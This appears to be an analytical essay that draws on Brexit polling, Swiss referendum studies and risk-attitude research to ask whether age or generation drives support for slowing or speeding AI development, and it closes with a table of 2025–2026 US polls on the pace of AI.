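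Education explains much of the difference between boomers and younger generations. An extra year of full-time education is associated with about 2 points more support among people born before the Second World War, over 5 points among boomers and about 3 among millennials. Younger people have also spent more years in education. But the surveys do not record income or wealth, so some of this association may reflect people's economic position rather than what they learned.

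The national swings had little to do with age or generation. Support was unusually low in the 1970s, high in the 1990s and low again around 2010. The makeup of the population changes far too slowly to explain these swings.

Eichengreen and colleagues calculated that aging and the replacement of generations had together lowered support for EU membership by only about 3 points over roughly half a century. They expected the decline to reverse by about 2050, as well-educated young people replaced the boomers, but thought national swings in opinion would matter much more.

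### How secure is the age effect?

The estimate of the age effect is less certain than the evidence for large national swings. The smoothness penalty applies only to bends, so it cannot separate how much of a steady trend comes from age and how much from generation. The method attributes as much as it can to those two effects and the rest to the national mood, which in practice assumes that the mood has no long-run trend. If support slowly declined among people of all ages, the method would wrongly attribute some of that decline to aging.

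Such a decline could have happened because the question changed. In 1975 it was about a Common Market, and by 2016 it was about a much more integrated union. Someone who wanted free trade but no political union could have voted to stay in 1975 and to leave in 2016 without changing their mind. Eichengreen and colleagues acknowledge that this may bias their estimates. Average support shows no clear trend since the 1960s, but the arrival of more pro-European generations could have offset falling support within each generation.

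Support still fell with age when growth and unemployment replaced the national mood in the analysis, and when the analysis was repeated on a separate set of surveys with about 25,000 answers. These checks make a statistical accident unlikely, but economic conditions would not capture the EU's gradual change.

Young Britons began to be keener on Europe than their elders in 1984, according to LSE's *1984 the year when young Britons started to become more europhile* (2017). If aging were the only influence, the gap should always have existed. Eichengreen and colleagues can explain its absence in the 1970s, because many older people then belonged to the pro-European generations born before the boomers, but this means even their account relies on differences between generations.

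### What changed after the referendum

British opinion has turned against Brexit since 2016. In August of that year, 46% of people thought Britain had been right to vote to leave and 42% thought it had been wrong (Frese, Härkönen and Hix, *Will support for Brexit become extinct?*). By June 2025 the figures were 31% and 56% (YouGov, *Nine years after the EU referendum where does public opinion stand*), and a year later they were 30% and 57% (YouGov, *What do Britons think of Brexit 10 years since the referendum*).

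More in Common's *10 years on* (2026) reports that 48% would vote to rejoin the EU and 28% to stay out. Among people who chose a side, the split is 63% to 37%, with the pro-EU share up about 15 points since the referendum. Some of this support depends on the terms. YouGov found 55% in favor of rejoining, but only 35% if Britain had to give up its old exemptions from EU policies such as the euro.

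Peter Kellner, a former president of YouGov, has estimated how much of the change comes from voters dying and others coming of age. The table uses his figures, in millions of votes.

| Change since 2016 | Remain or rejoin | Leave or stay out |
|---|---|---|
| Votes in the referendum | 16.1 | 17.4 |
| Voters who have died | −2.1 | −3.8 |
| New voters, at 60% turnout | +3.5 | +0.7 |
| People who changed their minds, net | +2.5 | −2.5 |
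| Total in October 2026 | 20.0 | 11.8 |

Deaths alone raise the pro-EU share from 48% to 51%. New voters bring it to 55%, and people who changed their minds bring it to 63%. By this count, generational replacement accounts for almost half of the shift. Frese and colleagues attribute about 35% of the fall in support for Brexit between 2016 and 2022 to generational replacement. They calculated how the poll results would have changed if only the sizes of birth cohorts had changed, and not their views.

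These estimates depend heavily on how many young people would vote. In 2018 Kellner predicted that voter deaths and newly eligible voters alone would give Remain a majority from January 19, 2019 (The Independent, *Leave voters dying and Remainers reaching voting age means majority will soon*). Hearne disputed this in 2019, assuming that many new voters would not register or turn out, and found Leave still ahead by nearly 700,000 votes.

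Kellner also assumes that people do not become more Eurosceptic as they age. If they do, by half a point a year, the surviving voters of 2016 would now be about 5 points less favorable to the EU, which would cancel most of the 7-point gain from replacement. The national swing toward the EU would then be larger than it looks, because it also had to offset this drift.

Kellner thinks people's views on Brexit have not shifted with age. Frese and colleagues found that people born in 1954 or earlier supported Brexit about as much in 2022 as in 2016, while younger groups turned further against it. That fits a generational divide, but it would also fit an age effect if the national swing against Brexit had been just strong enough to hide it among older people, as in the invented table.

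Comparing people of the same age in different years rules out aging as the cause of any difference. Voters under 25 now oppose Brexit by ten to one, according to *A change of heart* (Kellner, 2026). That is about 91% of those with an opinion, up from the 73% of voters that age who chose Remain in 2016. But this 18-point increase is not much larger than the national swing, so it doesn't prove that the newest generation is unusually pro-European.

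Young people's reasons for wanting to rejoin the EU could also reflect either their age or their generation. Ball (2026), in *Generation Join couldn’t vote in 2016. Now they want the EU back*, reports that they want to live and work on the continent. Many may care less about this once they have a home and children. But in IBTimes UK's *Brexit Backlash*, Luke Tryl of More in Common calls Brexit a formative political moment even for those who were too young to vote. Such experiences may shape a generation's views for life.

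Eichengreen and colleagues were right to expect large national swings. Their early 2019 article in BRINK News, *Conventional Wisdom on Brexit and Voter Age May Be Wrong*, attributed the shift in opinion to what people had learned about Brexit since the vote. Later evidence supports this explanation. According to Kellner, 57% of Leave voters in 2017 expected a stronger economy and less immigration, but by 2024 most felt these hopes had not been met. Still, demographic change seems to have mattered more than Eichengreen and colleagues suggested, unless aging has had an unnoticed effect in the opposite direction.

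### Will young people keep their views on AI?

If young people's views on AI come from growing up with chatbots, they will carry those views into old age. If the views come from being young, for example from having to find a first job, they will gradually become less common as the electorate ages.

This distinction could change even the direction of a forecast. Suppose the median voter's age rises from 52 to 55 over the next thirty years, with the invented β of half a month of extra delay for each year of age. If the difference comes from aging, the median voter will want to wait six weeks longer than today's. If it is generational, birth year matters instead, and the median voter will have been born 27 years later than today's. The preferred wait would then fall by more than 13 months if each new generation continued the trend.

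Polling on AI is far too recent to show which is right. Pollsters have asked regularly about the pace of AI only since about 2023. An age effect as large as the one Eichengreen and colleagues estimated would change a group's answers by about one and a half points in three years, which is less than the margin of error in most polls. AI has also changed a great deal in that time, so people who answer the same question in different years may have very different systems in mind, just as people asked about Europe first had the Common Market in mind and later the EU.

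The distinction matters less for decisions in the next few years. By Kellner's count, deaths and new voters have shifted the balance on Brexit by about 0.7 points a year, even with a very wide gap between old and young voters. At that rate, this turnover would move opinion on AI by only about four points in the six years before the forecast arrival of AGI. A serious AI accident or a major medical success could easily change opinion by more than that at every age.

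## Climate policy and other projects that pay off late

If reforms work like investments, as Messner and Polborn argue, then as people age they should become less willing to support policies whose costs come years before their benefits, such as climate policy or large construction projects. Switzerland is the best place to test this because, since the early 1980s, surveys have recorded how people of each age voted in its referendums.

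### Three hundred Swiss votes

In *The Generation Gap in Direct Democracy*, Ahlfeldt, Maennig and Mueller (2019) combined surveys on 305 of the 312 federal referendums held between June 1981 and May 2017. Interviewers phoned about 1,000 eligible voters within three weeks of each ballot. Roughly half had voted, which gave the researchers 177,851 individual votes to study.

They coded each vote by whether the person voted to change the law or keep it as it was, and by whether the vote matched the position of the political left or right. A left-wing vote could mean a liberal position on the army or foreign treaties, a greener one on energy and transport, support for workers and families, or a preference for taxes that fall more on the rich. Some left-wing votes were also votes for the status quo, such as a yes in 1994 to keeping a charge on heavy trucks.

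Some of the classifications are debatable. The researchers classify a 1989 proposal on speed limits as environmental but a 2001 one as a question between generations. But the main result hardly changes when they leave out the 54 referendums that were hardest to classify.

### Ranking the generations

As with Brexit, the researchers had to separate the effects of age, generation and national mood. To remove the effect of national mood, they ranked the age groups in each five-year period from most left-wing to most right-wing, after adjusting for income, education, home ownership and other traits. If the whole country moves to the right, every group moves with it and the ranking stays the same.

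Suppose that people aged 20, 40 and 60 cast 60%, 50% and 40% of their votes for the left, so they rank 1, 2 and 3 from most to least left-wing. Twenty years later the country has moved five points to the right, and people of those ages cast 55%, 45% and 35% of their votes for the left. The people who were 20 are now 40 and have moved from rank 1 to rank 2. They would have moved the same way if the national swing had been 15 points, or zero.

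Ahlfeldt and his co-authors scaled the ranks so that a generation whose views depended only on age would climb one rank a year. On average, Swiss generations climbed 0.62 ranks a year toward the right. The rate was 0.58 before age 50 and 0.92 after.

However, the method has a serious weakness. It removes national swings but cannot separate the effect of aging from a steady trend between generations. If nobody in a country ever changed their mind, but each generation was slightly more left-wing than the one before, new voters would always enter at rank 1 and everyone else would climb one rank a year. The method would then show the largest possible aging effect, even though aging had no effect.

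Other patterns in the data help show how much of the 0.62 is real. Views on unemployment benefits and the retirement age shift sharply around 60, when people stop working and no longer gain from either. A steady trend between generations would not produce a break at that age, so aging very probably matters for these votes. Generations matter too. In the 1980s, people in their twenties voted with the left 13 percentage points more often than people in their seventies, but by the 2010s the gap was only 6 points. If aging had the same effect in both decades, the generations must have changed. The researchers find that baby boomers are more left-wing than the generations before and after them, even at the same age.

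### Environmental votes

The next table divides the referendums into the four groups that Ahlfeldt and colleagues used. The third column compares how often 80-year-olds and 20-year-olds with similar incomes, education and other traits voted with the left.

| Kind of referendum | Number | Left-wing votes at 80 compared with 20 | Climb toward the right, ranks per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideological, such as the army, treaties and immigration | 145 | 6 points lower | 0.60 |
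| Environmental | 48 | 10 points lower | 0.40 |
| Generational, such as working hours and family benefits | 33 | More than 15 points lower | 0.27 |
| Fiscal, such as taxes and state pensions | 79 | No steady trend | 0.03 |
| All | 305 | 6 points lower | 0.62 |

The last two columns can disagree because ranks measure how consistently the age groups follow an order, not how far apart they are. The difference in points matters more for predicting election results.

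The environmental group contains 25 referendums on transport, 14 on energy and nine on protecting nature, so many of them concern climate change only indirectly. A gap of 10 points over 60 years of age is about a sixth of a point per year, so an electorate eight years older would give a typical environmental proposal about 1.3 points less support. That is about a third of the effect in the Swiss pension vote of 2024.

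The evidence that aging itself causes the environmental gap is weaker than the evidence for votes on work and retirement. The climb of 0.40 ranks a year is statistically significant only by a loose standard. It is also fairly steady through life, as it would be if it reflected a trend between generations. The researchers find that people born since the Second World War are greener than earlier generations were at the same age, perhaps because they grew up with more public debate about the environment. If part of the gap is generational, that part will disappear as the older generations die, and an aging electorate could become greener.

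### Self-interest, habit or conservatism

Older people might vote against environmental laws because they expect to die before the benefits arrive, or just because they are used to the way things are. Ahlfeldt and his co-authors tested the second explanation with their other code, which records votes for and against change. If habit were the main reason, people should turn against change of every kind as they age.

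Generations climbed only 0.19 ranks a year toward the status quo, too little to distinguish from chance. When the researchers compared groups that were equally attached to the status quo, the climb toward the right barely fell, from 0.62 to 0.61. On taxes and public spending, older people became more willing to vote for change. The researchers conclude that self-interest explains the age gap better than habit does. The journal version, *The generation gap in direct democracy* (2022), keeps that conclusion.

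The test works worst on environmental questions, which matter most here, because 79% of votes on them were either for both a greener law and change or against both. Too few votes separate the two motives to tell which one influenced older voters.

A third possibility is that people become more conservative in general as they age. 80-year-olds were 6 points less likely than 20-year-olds to take the left's side on ideological questions, and age gaps on the army and foreign treaties are hard to explain by how many years voters have left. If the same drift affects environmental votes, it accounts for 6 of the 10 points, leaving only about 4 for short horizons. Short horizons would then shift the vote by roughly half a point in an electorate eight years older.

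### Five different results

The researchers recalculated the votes as if the voters' age mix had stayed as it was in the early 1980s. Five referendums would have gone the other way, each toward the left. All five took place after the start of 2004 and make up about one in twenty referendums since then. Support for left-wing positions in 2017 would have been a little more than one percentage point higher. The abstract of the 2022 version no longer mentions the five reversals, so they are best read as a rough indication.

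A one-point shift over 35 years is small. The average left-wing share of the vote fell by about four points between the 1990s and the 2010s, partly because the Swiss were voting on different questions.

The count is a weaker guide to the future than it seems. A younger electorate in 2010 would also have included more people from later generations, so the calculation gives a similar answer whether the gap comes from aging or from birth year. These two explanations lead to different forecasts.

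### A railway station in Stuttgart

Stuttgart 21, a plan to replace the main station in Stuttgart, Germany, with an underground one, is a purer case of a project that pays off late. It was expected to cost €6.5 billion, and passengers would put up with at least ten years of disruption before they got faster trains and the city could build on the old tracks. Protests grew so large that the state of Baden-Württemberg held a referendum in November 2011 on whether to withdraw its share of the funding. About 59% of voters chose to keep paying.

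Ahlfeldt, Maennig and Steenbeck (2016), in *Après nous le déluge?*, compared the results in all 1,101 of the state's municipalities. Each extra year in the average adult's age went with 1.8 points more opposition. This fell to 1.2 points after the researchers adjusted for distance from Stuttgart, income, education and similar differences, and to 0.7 points after they also adjusted for party support and the old rivalry between Baden and Württemberg.

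These numbers are too large to describe individual voters. If they did, an 80-year-old would have been 43 to 70 points more likely than a 20-year-old to oppose the station, compared with a gap of 10 points on Swiss environmental votes. The researchers also tried to rule out hidden differences between towns by predicting each town's average age from its old industries and its share of children in 1950 and 1961. Some of those estimates reach 4 points per year of average age, which would imply an impossible gap of 240 points. Something else about older towns must have made residents of all ages dislike the project.

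Older towns were less favorable to Stuttgart 21, even though conservatives supported the project and the Greens opposed it. A general drift to the right would have made these towns more favorable, so conservatism cannot explain the result. Dislike of change could explain it as well as a short time horizon can. It was also reasonable for older voters to doubt that they would ever use the station, since construction began in 2010 and the station had still not opened fifteen years later.

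Ahlfeldt and his co-authors then asked how the same vote might go in an older Germany. The average adult was 50.6 years old in 2011 and is officially projected to be 57.1 in 2060. Under the middle projection, opposition would grow by about 3 to 5 points in twenty years, not enough to overturn a lead of almost 18 points. The researchers also combined four estimates of the age effect with three population forecasts. After four decades, the project would lose in three of the twelve combinations, with the earliest defeat in 2037. The estimates probably exaggerate the effect of age, so even those three defeats look unlikely.

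### Similar votes elsewhere

The same researchers reviewed 82 referendums from 32 studies in the United States and Europe. Older voters were significantly more likely to choose the side that suited their own generation in about 49% of the referendums, and the other side in fewer than 10%. Chance alone would produce about two significant results in each direction, so age clearly matters in some referendums.

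Age matters most for schools, energy and health services. Older voters were less supportive of school spending in 12 of 15 cases and more supportive in none. But school spending is a weak test of whether older voters oppose projects that pay off late, because most of the money benefits other people's children however long the voter lives. Transport is a better test, and the review found no clear pattern there. Older voters did not consistently oppose large new sports facilities either.

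*Direct democracy and intergenerational conflicts in ageing societies* (2019), the journal version of the study, nevertheless says that support for projects with early costs and late benefits normally falls with age. That seems too strong. The energy results fit this pattern, but the mixed results for transport suggest that Stuttgart may be an unusual case.

The review found no age gap on animal protection, women's rights or urban development, where the old and the young have no obvious conflict of interest, according to a summary published by LSE. This supports self-interest over general conservatism as the explanation for age gaps. The Swiss votes on the army support the opposite explanation, so the review is inconclusive.

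### What surveys add on climate

Surveys can measure views on climate policy more directly than referendums do. In *Climate Change, Population Ageing and Public Spending* (2018), the economists Mark Andor, Christoph Schmidt and Stephan Sommer studied German households. Older people were less worried about climate change, though more worried about other global problems. They were also less likely to support renewable energy subsidies and wanted less public spending on the environment.

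This fits the prediction, but it does not show that having fewer years left causes the gap. Someone who thinks climate change is a minor problem will oppose spending on it at any age. The gap could also be generational.

Milfont and colleagues followed the same New Zealanders over time in *Ten-year panel data confirm generation gap but climate beliefs increase at similar rates across ages* (2021). In 2009, the younger ones were more convinced that climate change is real and that humans cause it. Over the next decade, people of all ages became more convinced, and the gap stayed about the same. Voorintholt and colleagues (2025) similarly found that worry grew among older British parents. The rise across New Zealand could still hide a small tendency for belief to weaken with age, and people who believe in climate change may not be willing to pay to prevent it.

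In *Fighting Climate Change* (2025), Dechezleprêtre, Fabre and colleagues surveyed more than 40,000 people in 20 countries. Support for a climate policy depended mainly on whether people thought it would cut emissions, whether it would hurt the poor, and whether their own household would lose. The last belief reflects self-interest, but as people estimate it themselves, so two 70-year-olds can disagree about whether a policy would hurt them.

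### Which AI policy pays off late?

Slowing AI resembles climate policy because society gives up some growth now to make a later catastrophe less likely. Speeding AI up resembles Stuttgart 21 because people live through lost jobs, construction and higher demand for electricity before most of the growth arrives. An older electorate's reluctance to wait for benefits can therefore lead it to favor either faster or slower AI development.

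| AI policy | Cost now | Benefit later | Effect of an older electorate | Sign of β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing AI | Lost growth, lower share prices | Lower risk of catastrophe | Less support for slowing | Negative |
| Speeding AI up | Disruption at work, construction | Faster growth | Less support for speeding up | Positive |

If exactly half of voters supported a proposal and the Swiss environmental gap applied to it, support would drop to 48.7% in an electorate eight years older, and the proposal would fail. That would speed up AI development if the proposal was a pause and slow it down if the proposal was a subsidy, so the Swiss data give a rough size for the effect of age but not its direction.

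Older voters could also reject both proposals and keep the present rules, which already favor fast development.

People may disagree about which effects come first. Someone who expects a catastrophe within five years and economic gains that build up over several decades should see slowing AI as the policy whose benefits come early. On that view, an older person who cares only about income and survival has more reason to slow AI, because most of the growth they would give up would come after their death. A large gain in life expectancy would change the calculation again.

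All of these effects shrink if powerful AI is close. At American death rates, the chance of living to see the benefits of a climate policy that takes 30 years to work is almost 90% for a 30-year-old, slightly better than even for a 52-year-old, and almost zero for an 80-year-old. Their chances of surviving the six years until AGI's forecast arrival are much closer together, at about 99%, 96% and 67%.

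The inequality *R > d + c/b* gives the same result. Suppose a policy's yearly benefit (*b*) is a tenth of its initial cost (*c*). If the benefits start in 20 years (*d*), people gain only if they have more than 30 years left to live (*R*). The cutoff is then about age 52, which is the age of the median American voter, so a slightly older electorate could reject the policy. If the benefits start in six years, people need only more than 16 years left, and the cutoff rises to about 70. The electorate would have to age by almost two decades before most voters were worse off under the policy. This holds for both a pause and a subsidy.

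Data centers are a partial exception. Their neighbors face noise and construction immediately, however soon AGI arrives, and people who expect to move or die within a few years may never see much of the extra tax revenue. If local votes on data centers follow the pattern in Stuttgart, towns with older residents should be more likely to vote against them. Researchers could test this by comparing those votes across towns. They should also survey individual voters, because the averages for Stuttgart's towns made age look far more important than it could have been.

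## Age and support for earlier risky technologies

Swiss voters have voted on whether to restrict nuclear power and genetic engineering, which both promised large benefits and raised fears of disaster. Older people were the least supportive of restrictions in two of these votes, although a general dislike of risk should have made them the most supportive. A third vote showed no clear age gap.

### Caution in private life

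People seem to become more cautious as they age. *Risk Attitudes Across The Life Course* (Dohmen, Falk and colleagues, 2017) uses two panel surveys, which question the same people repeatedly. In the German survey, people rated their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 in six of the years from 2004 to 2011, giving about 121,000 answers. In the Dutch survey, people responded every year from 1993 to 2011 to six statements about money, such as that they would never buy shares because of the risk, giving about 35,000 sets of answers.

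Willingness to take risks fell by about 0.023 standard deviations for each year of age. Men were more willing to take risks than women at every age, and the decline over ten years was about half the size of that gap. The decline was steady until about 65 and slower after that. Adjusting for education and income hardly changed it, and a German experiment with lotteries for real money produced a similar pattern.

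Like some of the Brexit research, the study used economic growth as a proxy for the national mood. Under this assumption, the Dutch become more cautious as they age, and people born later are also more cautious, by 0.014 standard deviations per birth year. In a single survey these effects partly cancel, so someone a year older is only about 0.010 standard deviations more cautious. A gradual nationwide shift toward caution would produce the same numbers, so the true effect of aging could be less than half the study's estimate.

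It is also uncertain how people's willingness to take risks changes in old age. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Risk-Taking Propensity Changes, Especially in Young Adulthood and in Older Age* reports that another study of the German panel found the most change in young adulthood and old age, rather than change slowing after 65.

Having fewer years left does not seem to explain why older people are more cautious. When Dohmen and colleagues adjusted for how often people think one, five or ten years ahead, the age pattern was almost unchanged. Willingness to take risks also did not rise again in old age, as it might if people grew bolder because they had less to lose.

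This caution may not carry over to politics. Someone who is nervous about shares can keep their money in a savings account, but voters rarely have such a clearly safe option. A cautious person might want to close nuclear plants for fear of an accident, or keep them open for fear of power cuts. A cautious voter might want to pause AI development, but an 80-year-old could think that waiting longer for better medicine is the greater danger.

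### Nuclear power

Age made little difference to support for converting retired coal plants into nuclear plants in ecoAmerica's *American Climate Perspectives Survey 2025 Volume V Toplines* (2025), a survey of 1,003 US adults. Among people under 35, 71% were in favor, compared with 73% of all adults, which implies about 74% of those aged 35 and over.

But ecoAmerica's question suggested that conversion could make energy cleaner and more reliable, which may have hidden disagreement. Republicans and Democrats were equally supportive, at 77%. When Pew Research Center asked a more neutral question in spring 2025, 59% of adults favored more nuclear plants, including 69% of Republicans and 52% of Democrats, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Recent surveys confirm high levels of U.S. nuclear support*. If the wording of ecoAmerica's question could hide a 17-point party gap, it could also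 hide an age gap. Men and women differed even more than the parties in an earlier Pew poll, with 71% of men and 44% of women in favor, according to America's New Majority Project's *Americans Favor the Expansion of Nuclear Power*.

Support for nuclear power in Pew's polls rose by 16 points between 2020 and 2025. Most of the rise must have come from people who changed their minds, because fewer than one in ten American adults in 2025 had turned 18 since 2020. The Daily Climate's *Nuclear energy gains ground as young Americans shift opinions* credits a younger generation that wants nuclear power to help fight climate change, unlike older environmentalists who remember the Chernobyl disaster of 1986.

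In November 2016, 45.8% of Swiss voters supported a Green Party proposal, made after the Fukushima accident, to limit nuclear plants to 45 years of operation. Three of the country's five plants would have closed in 2017 and the last in 2029. Lutz and Lebert (2017), in *VOTO-Studie zur eidgenössischen Volksabstimmung vom 27. November 2016*, surveyed 1,062 people who had voted. Support was between 46% and 55% in every age group under 70, but only 32% among people aged 70 and over. Everyone in that oldest group had been about 40 or older at the time of Chernobyl, so memories of that accident do not explain how the Swiss voted.

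Voters under 70 split almost evenly, so voters 70 and older accounted for most of the margin of defeat. The proposal would have failed even without them, because it also needed a majority of the 26 cantons and won only six.

Lutz and Lebert compared age groups without adjusting for other differences, but their figures limit how much those differences could explain:

- **Sex.** Women were 6 points more favorable than men, far less than the 21 points between the youngest and oldest voters.
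- **Education.** People with a university-level education were about 16 points more favorable than everyone else. Even if every young voter had a degree and nobody over 70 did, this would not explain the whole age gap.
- **Party.** Support was about 80% among followers of the Greens, the Social Democrats and the Green Liberals, and about 20% among followers of the two main right-wing parties. To explain the age gap, the right's share of voters would have to be about a third of the electorate larger among the oldest than among the youngest. Party probably explains some of the gap, but not all of it.

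Party still predicted an individual's vote much better than age did. By Lutz and Lebert's measures of association, party accounted for about 24% of the variation in votes and age for about 2%.

Most of those who voted against the proposal (63%) still wanted a Switzerland without nuclear power, but 82% thought the timetable was unrealistic and 42% mentioned worries about the electricity supply. The vote was more about how fast to give up nuclear power than whether to do so, which makes it a closer parallel to the pace of AI development than a general poll on nuclear power.

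It also shows that personal caution predicts political views poorly. Women and older people are both less willing to take risks in their own lives, but women were more eager to close the plants, while the oldest voters were the most opposed.

### Genetic engineering

In November 2005, 55.7% of Swiss voters approved a five-year ban on growing genetically modified crops. Environmental groups had proposed the ban with the support of the farmers' association. The next table compares this result with the nuclear vote. The 2005 figures come from Hirter and Linder (2005), in *Analyse der eidgenössischen Volksabstimmung vom 27. Nov. 2005*, who surveyed about 600 voters, only 48 of them under 30.

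| Age | Yes to the crop ban, 2005 | Yes to the nuclear phase-out, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 56% | 53% |
| 30–39 | 60% | 52% |
| 40–49 | 65% | 55% |
| 50–59 | 63% | 46% |
| 60–69 | 47% | 48% |
| 70 and over | 43% | 32% |

Support for the crop ban was about 17 points lower among people over 60 than among younger voters. Sex, education and income made no significant difference to the vote, so they are unlikely to explain the age gap. Party mattered less than in the nuclear vote and accounted for about 4% of the variation in votes, compared with 3% for age. The widest gap between parties was 39 points, so party could explain the whole age gap only if older and younger voters had very different party loyalties.

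Opponents of the ban worried mostly about its effect on research, which 69% of them mentioned. This worry was especially common among older people and the highly educated. Another 13% of opponents disliked genetic engineering and voted no by mistake, thinking that a no vote was a vote against it.

An older electorate would probably have approved the ban too. At the rates of support in the survey, people over 60 would have had to cast about 70% of the votes to defeat it, and they cast a little over a third.

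The table also suggests that the gap may be generational. Support dropped at about age 60 in 2005 and at about 70 in 2016, so both drops separate people born before about 1946 from people born later. Voters who were in their fifties in 2005 strongly supported the crop ban, and in 2016, when they were in their sixties, they supported the nuclear phase-out slightly more than the average voter did. Ahlfeldt and colleagues found a similar postwar divide in Swiss environmental votes.

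If this explanation is right, the people who resisted these restrictions are now 80 or older, and the next generation of pensioners may not vote as they did. But two votes on different technologies are weak evidence, and the margins of error for the oldest groups are about 6 to 10 points.

An earlier vote also counts against a purely generational explanation. In June 1998 the Swiss rejected a proposal to ban genetically modified animals, the release of any modified organism, and patents on modified animals and plants, with only 33.3% in favor. Hardmeier and Scheiwiller (1998), in *Analyse der eidgenössischen Abstimmungen vom 7. Juni 1998*, found that neither voters under 30 nor people born since 1959 as a whole were notably more critical of genetic engineering than the average voter. Support for the ban varied widely by party, income and sex. It was 46% among Social Democrats and 8% among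 Liberals, 49% in the poorest households and 22% in the richest, and 39% among women and 28% among men.

No age gap appeared in 1998, though one should have if people born before 1946 had always been friendlier to new technology. One possible reason is that the 1998 proposal would have affected medical research, which uses modified animals to study disease, while the 2005 ban covered only farming. Younger voters who supported a ban on modified crops may not have wanted to give up new medicines.

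### The promise of cures

In November 2004, 66.4% of Swiss voters approved a law allowing research on stem cells from human embryos, which scientists hoped would lead to treatments for incurable diseases. This vote comes closest to testing whether older people support a technology because it might help them live longer. *Analyse der eidgenössischen Volksabstimmung vom 28. Nov. 2004* (Hirter and Linder, 2004) found that 44% of supporters gave medical progress as a reason, but older supporters mentioned new treatments no more often than younger ones did.

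This is mild evidence against the idea that older voters will embrace AI because it might extend their lives. Nearly everyone, including 65% of the law's opponents, agreed that the research gave patients new hope. Moral objections divided people much more. Only 41% of weekly churchgoers voted for the law, compared with 77% of those who went to church only for occasions such as weddings and funerals.

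But the benefit people could hope for in 2004 was much smaller than the one in Bostrom's argument. Stem cells might eventually cure particular diseases, and an 80-year-old had little reason to expect a treatment in time. A credible promise of 20 more years of life could have a stronger effect.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Each vote resembles a decision on AI in some ways but not in others.

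| Technology | Feared harm | Promised benefit | Main difference from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | A severe accident, mostly regional | Reliable electricity | The plants had run for decades, and voters knew what an accident looked like |
| Modified crops | Damage to nature and health | Better farming | No one in Switzerland was growing them, so a ban took nothing away |
| Stem cells | Moral wrongs and misuse, such as cloning | New treatments | No risk of a catastrophe |

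Many people already use AI, so they would lose more from a pause than the Swiss lost from the crop ban. Support for an AI pause would therefore probably be lower, at any age, than support for that ban was. The ban was also popular partly because it was temporary. A pause for reflection made sense to 73% of voters, including 55% of those who voted against the ban.

None of these votes involved weighing a risk of worldwide catastrophe against a chance of living much longer, so they cannot show whether older people would accept the gamble in Bostrom's model. They are evidence against the simpler prediction that older voters will restrict a technology because they are more cautious. If the age gaps of 2005 and 2016 came from aging itself, support for the restrictions would have been two or three percentage points lower in an electorate eight years older.

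Voters may care as much about who proposes a restriction as about what it restricts. Environmental groups or the Greens backed all three proposals to limit nuclear power or genetic engineering, and the government opposed all three. Older voters may have rejected the proposals because they distrusted the Greens, whatever they thought of the technology. Trust in the government does not seem to explain the nuclear result, since people who trusted it more were slightly more likely to vote against its advice. If conservative politicians or religious leaders led a campaign to slow AI, older voters might respond quite differently.

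## Age and what people want on the pace of AI

Referendums on nuclear power and modified crops are indirect evidence of what people think about AI; American pollsters now ask directly about its pace and how far the government should regulate it. Most Americans say AI is moving too fast and the government does too little about it, but the polls differ on whether older or younger people feel this more strongly.

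In two polls, younger people were more cautious about AI than older people. In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). People under 30 were more concerned than people aged 60 and over (Fortune, 2026, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*). In December 2025, Fox News asked voters to choose between careful development and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development, and voters under 30 were more likely to do so than voters aged 65 and over (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

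Three polls found older Americans less comfortable with AI or its pace than younger ones. In a May 2026 poll by The Economist/YouGov (2026), 79% of people aged 65 and over said AI was moving too fast, compared with 64% of those under 30, according to YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026). YouGov's *More expect artificial intelligence (AI) to affect economy negatively than positively* (2026) reports that in another Economist/YouGov poll three weeks later, younger adults were more likely to think the pace was about right. The age gap was widest in AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of likely voters in which the share more concerned than excited about AI rose from 41% among the youngest to 73% among the oldest.

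In other surveys, age made little difference or the result depended on how many people had no opinion. These surveys include two waves of Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and Pew Research Center's *Young adults are more skeptical about AI’s future impact* (2026). Pew surveyed 5,119 adults, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026).

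The table shortens the questions and lists results from youngest to oldest. Annenberg and Pew use the age groups 18–29, 30–49, 50–64 and 65 and over, while the AI Policy Institute's youngest group is 18–34. Quinnipiac's five groups run from Generation Z, born from 1997 to 2008, to the Silent Generation, born from 1928 to 1945. In a random sample, the pollster picks people by chance, for example from phone numbers or voter files. In an opt-in sample, people sign up to take part, usually for payment.

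| Poll | Dates | Sample | Question | Result by age | Democrats, Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balara, Fox News | Dec 12–15, 2025 | 1,001 registered voters, random | Develop AI carefully, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China? | Carefully: higher under 30 than at 65+ | Higher among Democrats |
| Pew Research Center | Feb 17–23, 2026 | 5,119 adults, random | Will AI's impact on society over 20 years be positive or negative? | Negative: 48%, 39%, 38%, 35% | – |
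| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Feb 17–Mar 20, 2026 | 1,330 adults, random | Has government done too little, too much or the right amount to regulate AI? | Too little: 70%, 57%, 65%, 73% | 77%, 53% |
| Quinnipiac University | Mar 19–23, 2026 | 1,397 adults, random | Is the government doing enough to regulate the use of AI? | No: 78%, 75%, 76%, 74%, 55% | 88%, 59% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19, 2026 | 1,320 adults, random | Same as in spring | Too little: 74%, 64%, 67%, 70% | 80%, 58% |
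| Labow, AP-NORC | Sept 24–28, 2026 | 2,140 adults, random | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | Concern: higher under 30 than at 60+ | Too fast: 76%, 54% |
| YouGov | May 9–11, 2026 | 1,549 adult citizens, opt-in | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | Too fast: 64% under 30, 79% at 65+ | 77%, 68% |
| YouGov | May 29–June 1, 2026 | 1,604 adult citizens, opt-in | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | About right: 28% under 45, 18% at 45+ | 20%, 28% |
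| AI Policy Institute | June 10–11, 2026 | 1,007 likely voters, opt-in | More excited about the growth of AI, or more concerned about the risks? | Concerned: 41%, 50%, 53%, 73% | 61%, 52% |
| AI Policy Institute | June 10–11, 2026 | Same voters | Should government help companies develop AI quickly, or review models for safety? | Review: 55%, 69%, 67%, 78% | 74%, 62% |

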